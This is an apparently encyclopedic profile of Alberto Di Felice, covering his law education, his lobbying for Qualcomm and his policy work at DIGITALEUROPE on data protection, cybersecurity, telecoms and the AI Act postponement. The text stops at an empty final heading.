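# Alberto Di Felice: legal training and policy career at DIGITALEUROPE

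## Legal training and seven years at Qualcomm, to 2018

Alberto Di Felice studied law in Italy and has worked on European Union technology policy since about 2011. He spent the first seven years at Qualcomm, an American company that designs chips for mobile devices. In February 2018 he joined DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels trade association that represents technology companies and national industry associations before the EU institutions. He led its work on privacy, cybersecurity and telecoms and later became Policy and Legal Counsel. Publicly, his name appears mostly on conference programmes and in the staff contacts at the end of DIGITALEUROPE's papers on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Being listed as a contact shows that he was responsible for the subject, but doesn't show that he wrote the papers.

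### DIGITALEUROPE and its members

DIGITALEUROPE is a non-profit association of companies and national trade associations. According to its *Who we are*, it has 134 corporations and 45 national associations as members, which together represent over 56,000 businesses. Most of those businesses are small or medium-sized, according to its *Members*. Only 134 companies are direct members, so almost all of the 56,000 must belong to a national association and be represented in Brussels through it.

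DIGITALEUROPE's count of businesses has grown quickly. A brochure from DIGITALEUROPE (2021) gave 35,000 businesses, 39 national associations and 82 corporations. Its *Digital simplification package* (2025), dated 4 June 2025, gave "over 45,000" businesses, and its *AI omnibus* (2026), dated 16 February 2026, gave "over 56,000". New corporate members cannot account for 11,000 extra businesses in eight months. The increase more likely came from the national associations, either because new ones joined or because existing ones updated their counts.

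Each member has one vote, whatever its size or revenue. Members meet at least once a year in a General Assembly, which elects the Executive Board and approves the broad policy positions. The board has ten representatives of national associations and ten executives from corporate members. It decides final policy positions and appoints the chairs of the policy and working groups.

The director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, runs the association day to day with a staff of policy specialists. She came from business, and the European Commission's *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl* lists international posts at IBM and Oracle, the founding of the cloud provider GlobeIT and the presidency of the Danish ICT association's board. She also sat on the Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence. In October 2026 she still spoke publicly for the association, arguing in Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026) that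 Europe's technology ambitions will depend on factors beyond policymaking, such as investment, procurement and adoption.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that tracks business lobbying, has repeatedly described DIGITALEUROPE as a vehicle for the largest technology companies. An analysis by the Observatory and the group LobbyControl put the digital sector's lobbying budget in Brussels at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 (The Brussels Times, *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*). The ten biggest spenders included DIGITALEUROPE, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, which is a DIGITALEUROPE member.

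DIGITALEUROPE (2026) rejected the description in February, in reply to two other publications by the Observatory. It called the large technology companies "a small part of a broad membership base" that also includes manufacturing, healthcare and energy, and pointed out that all corporate members pay the same fee. Equal votes and equal fees are a fair answer to a charge of formal control, but they don't show who does the work in the policy groups, to which a company with a large Brussels office can presumably send more people than a small national association.

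### How the association works on a law

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which brings together ministers from the national governments, then each amend the proposal and negotiate until they agree on one text. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the process took around 20 months on average in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication.

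A trade association's staff agree a position with its members, publish it as a position paper in the association's name and take it to whichever institution is handling the text at that stage. DIGITALEUROPE's two papers on amending the AI Act are an example. It published the first in June 2025, before the Commission had made a proposal, to set out what the proposal should contain. Among other things, it asked that the strictest requirements apply only 12 months after the matching technical standards were published. The Commission made its proposal in November 2025, and DIGITALEUROPE addressed its February 2026 paper to Parliament and Council. It asked them to handle the postponement separately from the other changes, so that the other changes would not be rushed to meet the deadline.

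Di Felice was a named contact on both papers. DIGITALEUROPE's members agree such positions collectively, so the demands in the papers are evidence of what the organisation wanted but only weak evidence of his own views.

### Degrees, a privacy certificate and the question of practice

Di Felice holds degrees in law and European studies from the universities of Teramo and Trento, and a master's in diplomacy from the Institute for International Political Studies in Milan. The same sentence on his education appears in three profiles: the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*; *Alberto di Felice*, which the Brussels think tank Bruegel used for its September 2020 meetings; and *Alberto Di Felice*, from the Washington think tank ITIF. The three are best treated as a single account, probably supplied by him or his employer. None of them gives a year for any degree or makes clear which university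 awarded which degree.

The biographies also list him as a Certified Information Privacy Professional for Europe (CIPP/E). The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on data protection, awards this certificate to those who pass its examination. The evidence for the certificate is better than for his degrees, because the IAPP itself puts the letters after his name in *Alberto Di Felice, CIPP/E*.

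IAPP's *CIPP/E* presents the certificate as proof of an understanding of European and national data protection law, including the rules on sending personal data across borders. The syllabus in IAPP's *CIPP/E Body of Knowledge* (2025) has five parts:

- The largest, with 18 to 28 questions, covers the core of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Candidates need to know what counts as personal data, what an organisation must do after a breach, and what rights people have to see or erase their data.
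- Another 13 to 21 questions deal with the legal grounds for processing data, the information owed to the people concerned, and transfers outside the EU.
- Scope, accountability and enforcement take 8 to 18 questions.
- Compliance in particular settings, among them the workplace, surveillance, direct marketing and the internet, takes 8 to 16.
- The history of European data protection and the role of the institutions take 7 to 13.

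Some questions test recall, and others require the candidate to apply a rule to a situation. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits the certificate under an international standard for bodies that certify people.

Di Felice's CIPP/E certificate supports his competence in data protection, the field he worked in at Qualcomm and led in his first posts at DIGITALEUROPE. The current syllabus, in force since September 2025, also includes the AI Act, but his examination cannot have covered it, because Bruegel's 2020 profile already lists the certificate and the Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021.

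Di Felice's biographies do not establish whether he ever practised law. To become an *avvocato*, or qualified advocate, an Italian law graduate must complete a period of practical training, pass a state examination and enrol with the bar. None of his biographies mentions any of these steps or a law firm. Speaker biographies are only a few lines long, so a short traineeship before 2011 could easily have been left out. But these biographies include a privacy certificate, so they would probably also have included admission to the bar.

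The evidence supports calling Di Felice a lawyer only in the loose sense of someone with a law degree who does legal and regulatory work inside an organisation. It does not support calling him an advocate or saying he has represented clients. His later title of "Counsel" does not change this, because the duties the European Internet Forum lists for it are all in-house, such as analysing new legislation and overseeing DIGITALEUROPE's own data protection and antitrust compliance.

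### Qualcomm, about 2011 to early 2018

Qualcomm designs semiconductors that other companies manufacture. Its chips handle wireless communication in phones, laptops and cars, so it has an interest in most rules on who may use which radio frequencies, how devices connect and what happens to the data they send. In *Company*, e-camara's profile of the firm, Qualcomm described its Brussels office as "a pivotal point" for its government affairs work.

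Di Felice's biographies cover his seven years at Qualcomm in one sentence. He worked on several areas of EU technology policy: privacy, telecoms regulation, and the effect of digital technology on innovation and business models, including in connected cars and mobile health. The biographies don't give his job title or name any law or paper he worked on. The starting date of about 2011 is an inference, counted back from his arrival at DIGITALEUROPE in February 2018.

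The subjects are related, as connected cars show. A connected car has a modem that depends on telecoms rules and radio spectrum. It also produces location and driving data, much of which counts as personal data, and lets the manufacturer keep selling services long after the car is sold. Someone following EU policy on these cars would need some grasp of all three areas. It was also a busy period for privacy law, since the EU negotiated the GDPR between 2012 and 2016.

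Mobile health raised similar questions, but health apps handle data that the European Commission ranks among the most sensitive. The Commission's preferred remedy was a code of conduct, drafted by an industry team, that would explain to app developers how European data protection law applied to them. Di Felice has no known link to the code, which is included here as an example of what mobile health policy involved.

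Qualcomm's head of government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and North Africa was Wassim Chourbaji, an engineer who had managed radio spectrum for France Telecom before joining the company in 2006. Bruegel's profile *Wassim Chourbaji*, which dates from 2015 or later, lists the regional team's responsibilities as innovation, technology, spectrum, regulation, intellectual property, standardisation, security, antitrust and data protection. Di Felice's subjects match only part of that range, chiefly data protection and regulation, and he presumably worked alongside colleagues who handled spectrum and patents.

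Public records confirm, independently of his biographies, that Di Felice lobbied for Qualcomm in Brussels. LobbyFacts' *QUALCOMM Incorporated*, which republishes data from the EU's register of lobbyists, lists three European Parliament access passes in his name for the company. They ran from December 2014 to December 2015, from December 2015 to December 2016, and from 25 January 2017 to 24 January 2018. The last expired about a week before February 2018, the month he joined DIGITALEUROPE. This fits the biographies, but each pass lasts about a year, so he may not have left Qualcomm on the day his last one expired. Two or three colleagues held passes at the same time, so the team was small. Some colleagues had passes in 2013, but none is listed for him before December 2014, which may mean that his earlier work seldom took him to the Parliament.

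The same record lists Qualcomm's meetings with commissioners, their close advisers and the Commission's directors-general from late 2014. There were about thirty between January 2015 and the end of 2017. Many concerned the Digital Single Market, the Commission's programme for removing national barriers to digital trade, and others dealt with 5G, technical standards and patents. Di Felice's own subjects come up less often:

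- In February 2016 Qualcomm met Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for the Digital Single Market. The agenda included Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States.
- In September 2016 it attended a working lunch with Ansip on telecoms reform and roaming.
- In February 2017 it discussed standards and connected cars with advisers to the commissioner for industry.

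Mobile health is not on the list. LobbyFacts names the officials but not Qualcomm's representatives, so these entries show which issues the company lobbied the Commission's top officials on while Di Felice worked for it, but not whether he attended the meetings. Much policy work also happens with more junior officials, whose meetings the Commission did not routinely publish.

Qualcomm and DIGITALEUROPE already had close ties. Chourbaji chaired the association's spectrum group while he led Qualcomm's government affairs for the region, according to an older ITU profile, *Wassim Chourbaji*. Techritory's *Luigi Ardito* describes Ardito, another Qualcomm director, as chairman of the same group. As of April 2024, Qualcomm's entry in the EU register also listed DIGITALEUROPE among its affiliations. Di Felice very likely met the association's staff before 2018. However, these ties don't explain how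 he got the job, and his biographies don't list spectrum among the subjects he covered at Qualcomm.

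## Privacy, cybersecurity and telecoms policy at DIGITALEUROPE, from 2018

At DIGITALEUROPE, Di Felice took charge of cybersecurity as well as privacy and telecoms, which he had already followed at Qualcomm. He started as Senior Policy Manager and became Director for Infrastructure, Privacy and Security in early 2020. DIGITALEUROPE named him as a contact on papers in all three fields. Most of the papers went to regulators and officials who were deciding how to apply laws the EU had already passed.

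### From Senior Policy Manager to Director

DIGITALEUROPE listed Di Felice as Senior Policy Manager for Infrastructure, Privacy and Security in a paper on software updates dated 10 December 2018 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2018). He still had that title in the *Position paper on GDPR review* of 21 January 2020 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2020). He had become Director by 14 April 2020, twelve weeks later, when DIGITALEUROPE submitted comments to BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators (DIGITALEUROPE, 2020). These titles come from the contact lists in the dated PDFs. The lists on the association's web pages are less reliable because staff appear to update them after publication, so an old paper can show a newer title.

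His title in the first ten months is less certain. ITIF's undated biography calls him Senior Policy Manager and says he joined in February 2018, but it doesn't say that he started with that title.

The promotion seems to have changed his rank more than his work. ITIF's biography and Bruegel's later one, which calls him Director, describe the job in the same words: he led the Infrastructure, Privacy and Security teams and was responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and telecoms. The teams may have been small, since the January 2020 paper lists one colleague with him, a policy officer for both privacy and cybersecurity, and the other papers from these years that name him list nobody else.

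These subjects overlap, which was a practical reason to put them under one person. If hackers steal a company's customer records, the theft is a data breach under the GDPR and may also be a security incident under cybersecurity law. DIGITALEUROPE complained in the January 2020 paper that one such event could force a company to notify several authorities in different countries, with different deadlines and forms.

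### Data transfers after the Schrems II ruling

In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in a judgment known as Schrems II after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, noted that the court upheld the main alternative, standard contractual clauses, but attached conditions. These clauses are model terms in which a recipient outside the EU promises to protect the data. techUK (2020), the British technology association, wrote that companies using the clauses may now need extra safeguards against access by foreign authorities.

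In November 2020 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published draft recommendations on what those safeguards should be. DIGITALEUROPE asked the board to revise them in its *Response to draft EDPB Recommendations on supplementary measures for personal data transfers* (2020), dated 21 December, on which Di Felice was the only named contact.

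The dispute was mainly about data that the recipient has to read. The draft treated contracts and internal procedures as generally insufficient without technical measures, such as encryption with the key kept in Europe. But without the key, a foreign subsidiary can't read the records it needs to manage staff or answer customers. The draft included no effective technical measure for these cases, so the transfers would have to stop. Keeping all the data on European servers would not have helped, because remote access from abroad also counts as a transfer.

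DIGITALEUROPE gave the example of a European carmaker that has a joint venture in China. The carmaker would have to stop production there and would lose close to €15 billion in revenue in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE did not name the company or explain the figure.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be able to weigh the real risk of each transfer, including how interesting the data would be to a foreign government and whether the authorities had asked for such data before. It argued that the court had called for an assessment "in the light of all the circumstances of that transfer", and that the GDPR itself refers to the likelihood and severity of a risk. The Commission's new draft of the standard clauses already let companies take into account their past experience with government requests.

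DIGITALEUROPE also cited its own survey, which found that only 9% of companies based in Europe sent no data outside the EU and that an estimated 85% of companies operating in Europe used the standard clauses. techUK, a DIGITALEUROPE member, described the same figures as shares of DIGITALEUROPE's membership. If techUK was right, the figures are weak evidence about European business in general, because companies that join a Brussels trade association are more likely than most to operate across borders.

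The regulators' position also had a solid basis. The ruling required protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, and a contract between two companies does not bind a foreign intelligence service. A company that had never received a request for data could still receive one. In their draft, the regulators therefore told companies to disregard the likelihood of access, which they considered subjective. The board's chair, Andrea Jelinek, said the goal was to "enable lawful transfers" and help companies find measures that worked, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

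DIGITALEUROPE (2021) repeated its argument in May. The board's final text, in June 2021, let companies consider how foreign authorities apply the law in practice, which met part of the association's request. DIGITALEUROPE was not solely responsible for this, because the Commission's draft clauses took a similar approach and other associations had also responded. For transfers to the United States, the Commission approved a successor to Privacy Shield in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

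### Security updates and certification

In 2018 the EU had no general rule on how long the maker of a phone or a smart light switch had to keep fixing security flaws in its software. In a December 2018 paper that listed Di Felice as the contact, DIGITALEUROPE opposed setting a fixed period. It argued that a duty to supply updates for as long as people use a product would be too vague to be a legal obligation, and too expensive, because nobody knows what future updates will require. It said manufacturers would pass the cost on to buyers.

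The association also opposed fixed deadlines for repairing known flaws, such as the 60 days some researchers had suggested. DIGITALEUROPE said that a smartphone repair can involve the operating system's provider, the manufacturer, the mobile operator, a component supplier and the user, and that rushing it may create new risks. It supported more openness, recommending that manufacturers disclose the conditions under which they provide updates and give security researchers a public point of contact. It also said that governments that find unknown flaws should tell the manufacturer immediately.

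DIGITALEUROPE argued that a legal minimum would remove manufacturers' incentive to compete on longer support. This is hard to reconcile with research it quoted from the consultancy McKinsey, which found that customers regard security as a basic feature that does not merit a higher price. If so, manufacturers earn little from offering longer support, and competition is unlikely to make them offer it.

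The main objection to DIGITALEUROPE's position is that people keep using devices after the updates stop. The association acknowledged this with the example of the light switch, but concluded only that calling such a device insecure would be misleading. The EU eventually set a legal minimum in the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which generally requires manufacturers to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. As of December 2026, the act's main duties do not yet apply.

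DIGITALEUROPE was much more positive about certification, which also fell within Di Felice's remit. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a framework for EU-wide certificates that companies can use to show their products and services meet a given level of security. It also strengthened ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The association welcomed the law in *Cybersecurity Act gives Europe a new framework to increase trust* (2019) and later commented on plans for a cloud security certificate (DIGITALEUROPE, 2019).

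Progress was slow. ENISA opened the consultation on its first candidate scheme in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *ENISA launches public consultation for first candidate cybersecurity certification scheme* (2020). In 2025 the Commission was reviewing the Cybersecurity Act, and telecoms operators, trade unions and industry groups urged that ENISA stay free of political interference, Euronews (2025) reported. By April 2026 there was a proposal to replace the Act, and German industry responded to it in *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026).

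### Messaging apps and Slovenia's telecoms bill

The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in 2018, extended EU telecoms law to calling and messaging apps. It puts lighter duties on apps that only connect their own users than on those that can reach ordinary phone numbers. The Code is a directive, so every member state had to write it into national law by December 2020. A company offering one app across the EU therefore risked having to follow a different version of the rules in each country.

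DIGITALEUROPE raised this problem with BEREC in two papers that name Di Felice. *Response to draft BEREC Guidelines on the notification template* (2019) asked that companies be allowed to register with national regulators in English only. *Response to BEREC public consultation on 2020 Work Programme* (2019) asked for common guidance on which apps belong in which category. It also pointed out that some apps can only make outgoing calls, so the emergency services have no number to ring if the line drops.

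He was also the named contact, by then as Director, on DIGITALEUROPE's *Input on Slovenian draft law implementing the EECC* (2020), dated 15 October 2020. The association worked from a machine translation of the bill and apologised in advance for any misunderstandings. Its general request was that Slovenia should not go beyond the Code:

- An app should not count as a phone service merely because it uses a phone number to identify its users.
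- App providers should have lighter security duties than network operators, because they usually don't control the networks that carry their calls and messages.
- The bill called for detailed location data in emergencies, such as the floor and apartment number. DIGITALEUROPE wanted this only where it was technically feasible.
- In exceptional cases operators would have had to allow an interception on an oral order, with a written copy following within 48 hours, and they would have had to keep records of interceptions for 30 years. DIGITALEUROPE called these rules disproportionate and feared they would undermine end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the provider from reading messages.
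- Customers would have had 60 days to leave without charge after a change of contract, and the association asked for 30.

Many of these points were based on differences between the bill and the Code. On the last point, DIGITALEUROPE accepted that the Code allowed Slovenia to choose a longer period, but asked the government to give consumers less time so that companies could use one procedure across borders.

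The bill also touched on the security of 5G networks. In January 2020 the member states had agreed on a common set of measures, the 5G toolbox, which included restricting high-risk suppliers and, where necessary, excluding them from critical parts of the network, according to the European Commission (2020). The toolbox names no companies, but *On 5G, Brussels is up to the job*, published by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, took it to mean the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Slovenia's bill appeared to require government consent for some of mobile operators' contracts with providers outside the EU. DIGITALEUROPE asked that the authorities first be required to show evidence of a risk to national security. Huawei and its European competitors Ericsson and Nokia were all members at the time, and all three could probably accept a demand for evidence.

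In 2019 BEREC asked what 5G would mean for regulation. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) answered in September that current laws already provided a basis for dealing with any problems. In *BEREC’s early call for input on potential regulatory aspects of 5G* (2019), the European consumer organisation BEUC was less willing to rely on existing rules. It raised concerns about privacy, security, consumer choice and equal treatment of internet traffic, and wanted regulators to provide independent advice on what rules were needed.

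Slovenia passed its new telecoms law in 2022. In January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Code with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

### Public appearances

Only one of his talks from this period has a complete date. Bruegel lists him under the second day of its annual meetings, held online from 1 to 3 September 2020 because of the pandemic.

The French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques lists him for a one-hour seminar on 10 February titled "Can Europe take back control over GAFAM?" (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). The year was probably 2021, because the announcement refers to the EU's latest legislative packages, and the Commission had proposed two major laws on online platforms in December 2020. All five companies were members of DIGITALEUROPE that month, so he represented an association they belonged to.

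ITIF, Techritory and the European Internet Forum also published biographies of him in these years, but did not name an event or a date. None of the five organisations' pages records what he said. The nearest evidence on the February seminar's subject is DIGITALEUROPE's position. In an April 2020 paper, the first to give his title as Director, the association asked BEREC to concentrate on telecoms and leave digital platforms to the competition authorities.

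### A wider portfolio

Di Felice's responsibilities grew while he led this work. According to his later European Internet Forum biography, he headed work on cybersecurity, AI, data policy and privacy, telecoms, and consumer policy before becoming Policy and Legal Counsel. The earlier biographies don't mention AI, data policy or consumer policy, and the later one doesn't give the dates when he took them on.

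AI had already come up in the association's privacy work. The January 2020 paper on the GDPR argued that consent can be difficult or impossible to obtain for everything an AI system does with personal data, and that companies should be free to rely on the law's other grounds. Four days earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to EDPB consultation on Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) had disputed the board's view that banks should never leave a loan decision to AI alone. The association read the GDPR as giving people a right they can choose to exercise against automated decisions, not as banning them outright. The Court of Justice rejected that reading in December 2023, in a case about credit scores.

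The IAPP lists a 2022 talk by Di Felice on the AI Act at a data protection congress. This is the earliest dated sign that AI had become a separate subject in his work.

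## Policy and Legal Counsel, and the work on the AI Act, to 2026

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Di Felice left his director's post and became DIGITALEUROPE's Policy and Legal Counsel. He had led the work on one group of subjects and now worked with all of the association's policy teams. The EU finished negotiating the AI Act in the same months. DIGITALEUROPE published its two main papers on changing the Act while he was Counsel.

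### The post and its duties

DIGITALEUROPE (2023) still listed Di Felice as Director for Infrastructure, Privacy and Security Policy in a paper of 16 October 2023. He was Policy and Legal Counsel by 8 February 2024, the date of DIGITALEUROPE's *The GDPR six years in* (2024). None of the dated papers that name him calls the later post a directorship.

The European Internet Forum's profile describes four duties:

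- He forecasts and analyses new legislation with the policy teams, with a particular focus on priority files.
- He is in charge of the quality of all the association's policy papers and similar publications.
- He helps the projects team to connect its work with the policy work. One such project, ARISA, looked at how organisations teach their staff about AI, and DIGITALEUROPE later cited it when discussing the AI Act's rules on staff training.
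- He acts as data protection and antitrust compliance officer.

A trade association needs antitrust compliance because it regularly brings competitors together. EU competition law allows them to lobby jointly, but forbids them to fix prices, divide up customers or otherwise restrict competition among themselves. In 2018, for example, DIGITALEUROPE's members could jointly oppose a legal minimum period for security updates, but could not have agreed to stop supplying updates after two years. Exchanging sensitive information, such as future prices, can also break the law. The rules apply to the association as well as to its members, and the Commission can base a fine on the turnover of the members active in the affected market. Compliance officers in associations typically check agendas and minutes, and intervene when a discussion moves towards prohibited subjects.

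Di Felice's work as Counsel still covered his old subjects. DIGITALEUROPE listed him last, after the specialists, as a contact on papers about privacy, telecoms, cybersecurity and AI. This order is consistent with him reviewing papers across teams, although he was also last on the October 2023 paper, when he was still a director. DIGITALEUROPE's *Overcoming Europe's connectivity challenges to reclaim global leadership* (2024), dated 28 June, lists Milda Basiulyte as Senior Director for Cyber, Infrastructure & Competitiveness, so she had taken over at least part of his former portfolio.

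Some of these papers continued arguments from his years as director. DIGITALEUROPE had complained in 2020 that one cyberattack could require reports to several authorities. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (24 July 2024), it asked for a single reporting template. It also wanted the 24-hour deadline for reporting a security flaw to start only when the manufacturer has sufficient evidence that the flaw exists in its product and that someone is exploiting it.

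DIGITALEUROPE's *Pseudonymisation* (13 March 2025) dealt with data in which codes replace names, so that only someone with additional information can identify the people described. The association wanted regulators to accept that such data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Court of Justice largely agreed in September 2025, but held that the organisation collecting the data must still tell people who will receive their data.

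DIGITALEUROPE changed its position on reopening the GDPR. In February 2024 it called this premature, because nobody yet knew how newer laws such as the AI Act would affect data processing. Two years later it supported the Commission's plan to amend the GDPR's rules on personal data in AI, though it wanted changes to the wording.

### Talks on the AI Act and the position in 2023

The IAPP lists three talks by Di Felice on AI regulation:

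- "The AI Act: The State of The Art", at its European data protection congress in 2022.
- "Then and Now: The Progression of the AI Act", at the 2023 congress.
- A comparison of AI regulation in the EU, the UK, the United States and China, at a Brussels meeting on 30 November 2023. This was about a week before Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the Act.

The list gives only titles, and he has made no known press statement on the Act in his own name. The October 2023 paper is the closest evidence of what he was working on. He was its third contact, after the AI policy staff Julien Chasserieau and Bianca Manelli.

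DIGITALEUROPE addressed that paper to the negotiators. It asked for at least 48 months between the Act's entry into force and its application. It also wanted the bodies that already inspect medical devices and machinery to check the AI in them. It opposed Parliament's plan to make organisations assess how certain AI systems affect fundamental rights, which it called "unnecessary at best". The negotiators kept a version of the assessment and set shorter deadlines than DIGITALEUROPE had requested. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most high-risk requirements due after 24 months and those for AI in regulated products after 36. DIGITALEUROPE returned to all three subjects in June 2025.

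### June 2025: standards first

The AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit or helping the police. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I.

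The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Companies can choose whether to follow these standards, and a company that does is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to have the AI standards ready by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk requirements applied. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the bodies' internal estimates suggested that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026.

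The association therefore proposed an automatic rule under which each requirement with a standard in preparation would apply only 12 months after that standard was published. A standard published on 2 July 2026 would make the matching requirement binding on 2 July 2027, eleven months later than the Act's original date for Annex III systems. DIGITALEUROPE said companies needed the year to adapt their systems and train staff, and pointed out that the EU had repeatedly postponed its medical device rules for similar reasons.

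DIGITALEUROPE had a reasonable case for more time, because small companies in particular would struggle to work out how to comply without standards. But the proposed rule had no final date, so if a standard never appeared, the requirement would never apply. In that case, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, but DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish this fallback, arguing that it discourages companies from investing in standards. Together, the two proposals would have let delays in standard-setting postpone the requirements indefinitely. Companies also help write the standards, so some of those bound by the requirements would have had influence over when they took effect.

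The Cyber Resilience Act had the same problem. In its *Recommendations on updated draft CRA standardisation request* (2024), DIGITALEUROPE complained that 13 of the Act's 15 general standards would be ready only by 30 October 2027, less than two months before the law would apply.

### Machinery, medical devices and impact assessments

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, which included machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, manufacturers must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, alongside those of the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only once the Commission has written them into the product's law. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move all the Section A products to Section B.

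Its best argument was that manufacturers of medical devices containing AI would have fewer organisations to assess them, when manufacturers already faced delays. Many medical devices must be assessed by an independent organisation, called a notified body, before they can be sold. Notified bodies need a separate designation to check compliance with the AI Act, and only about 20 of the 44 for medical devices planned to apply for one.

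The drawback is that Section B sets no deadline for the Commission to act. Until it does, manufacturers must follow the product's own safety law but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements. How much this matters depends on the product. For example, the EU's new machinery law, which applies from January 2027, already covers some safety components that use machine learning. DIGITALEUROPE also asked that product rules never go beyond the AI Act, which would have limited in advance what those rules could require.

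Its third main request was to replace fundamental rights impact assessments with the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. The paper wrongly describes the fundamental rights assessments as a duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. Article 27 of the Act places that duty on certain deployers, the organisations that use the systems. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

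DIGITALEUROPE had correctly called it a duty on deployers in 2023, and a footnote in the June 2025 paper also mentions deployers, so the mistake was probably a drafting slip. Quality control was part of Di Felice's job, but no evidence shows whether he checked this passage. The mistake doesn't affect the main argument, because a deployer could still face two overlapping assessments.

When a bank scores loan applicants with AI, the two assessments partly overlap. The data protection assessment covers the risks that the bank's use of personal data creates for applicants, which can include discrimination. For the fundamental rights assessment, the bank must also say which groups the system is likely to affect, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain, and must notify the authorities of the results. Article 27 already lets the bank reuse whatever the data protection assessment covers.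 This provision only avoids duplicate work, though DIGITALEUROPE cited it as support for replacing the fundamental rights assessment entirely. Full replacement would have removed the notification and possibly some of the other content.

Several smaller requests would also have reduced outside scrutiny. The association wanted to abolish the public register of high-risk systems, which it considered a security risk, and to end authorities' access to source code. It also wanted to remove national authorities' power to demand further measures when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

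In the paper, DIGITALEUROPE combined deregulatory proposals with a call for the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, to become an independent body with wider powers across the EU. It argued that one office should not write rules, interpret them and impose fines while exposed to political pressure. It also wanted a new council through which industry would advise that body.

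### February 2026: separating the delay from the reform

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. The high-risk requirements would apply from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for the products in Annex I, but the Commission could bring these dates forward if it decided that enough compliance support was available. The proposal also included a few other changes, such as ending registration for Annex III systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk.

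DIGITALEUROPE replied on 16 February 2026, again listing Di Felice as the third contact after Chasserieau and Manelli. It agreed with the delay but objected to the package. Without a new law, the first high-risk requirements would apply on 2 August 2026, so Parliament and Council would have to adopt everything within a few months, with little time to consider larger changes. The association asked them to quickly pass a separate law containing only the delay, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates. The automatic 12-month rule was no longer its main request, probably because fixed dates offered companies more certainty than a decision by the Commission.

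Other business groups supported the split. The European Round Table for Industry's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* also called for a standalone postponement and cited the EU's sustainability rules as a precedent. In 2025 the EU had postponed those rules in under two months and negotiated their content later. On 12 March, 45 European associations asked for changes to Annex I, according to Agence Europe's *Europe's digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act*.

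For DIGITALEUROPE, the purpose of the split was to allow more reform. Its February paper repeated most of the June requests and added others:

- The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for providers of existing generative AI systems to start marking AI-generated content. DIGITALEUROPE wanted 12 months, covering more of the transparency rules and including deployers.
- Organisations must take steps to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it. The association supported the aim but wanted enforcement to wait until the high-risk requirements applied.
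- It wanted to drop the CE marking, the symbol by which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU rules, for high-risk AI systems. It considered the symbol unsuitable for software.

It now proposed that, if Parliament and Council would not abolish fundamental rights assessments, they should at least allow one combined assessment.

### The case against delay

Civil society groups, including the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), opposed weakening or postponing the Act, mainly out of concern for the people high-risk systems affect. Better standards in 2028 would not help a job applicant whom a biased program rejected in 2027. The Annex III requirements, which the omnibus postponed by 16 months, cover hiring, education, welfare benefits, policing and migration. Delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that waited.

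The industry replied that the Act could not yet work. Besides the missing standards, DIGITALEUROPE noted that only a limited number of member states had finished designating the authorities that would enforce it, and that several authorities did not expect to be fully operational before 2027. A requirement that nobody enforces protects people less than it appears to, but it is still binding. The Act also lets companies show compliance without harmonised standards, as DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged in June 2025, although doing so is harder and more expensive.

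The delay also means that more systems will stay exempt after the requirements start to apply. Under the Act's "legacy clause", high-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The Commission's proposal added that further units of an exempt type and model would be exempt too, even if the provider sold them after the start date. Under that reading, a company could launch a recruitment program in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements, provided it made no major changes. The Commission had put this reading only in the introductory recitals, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted it in the binding articles.

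Some postponement was hard to avoid by early 2026, because the standards were unfinished and the deadline was months away. The civil society objections apply more strongly to the legacy clause and the reduced scrutiny, because the lack of standards did not make either necessary.

### The outcome

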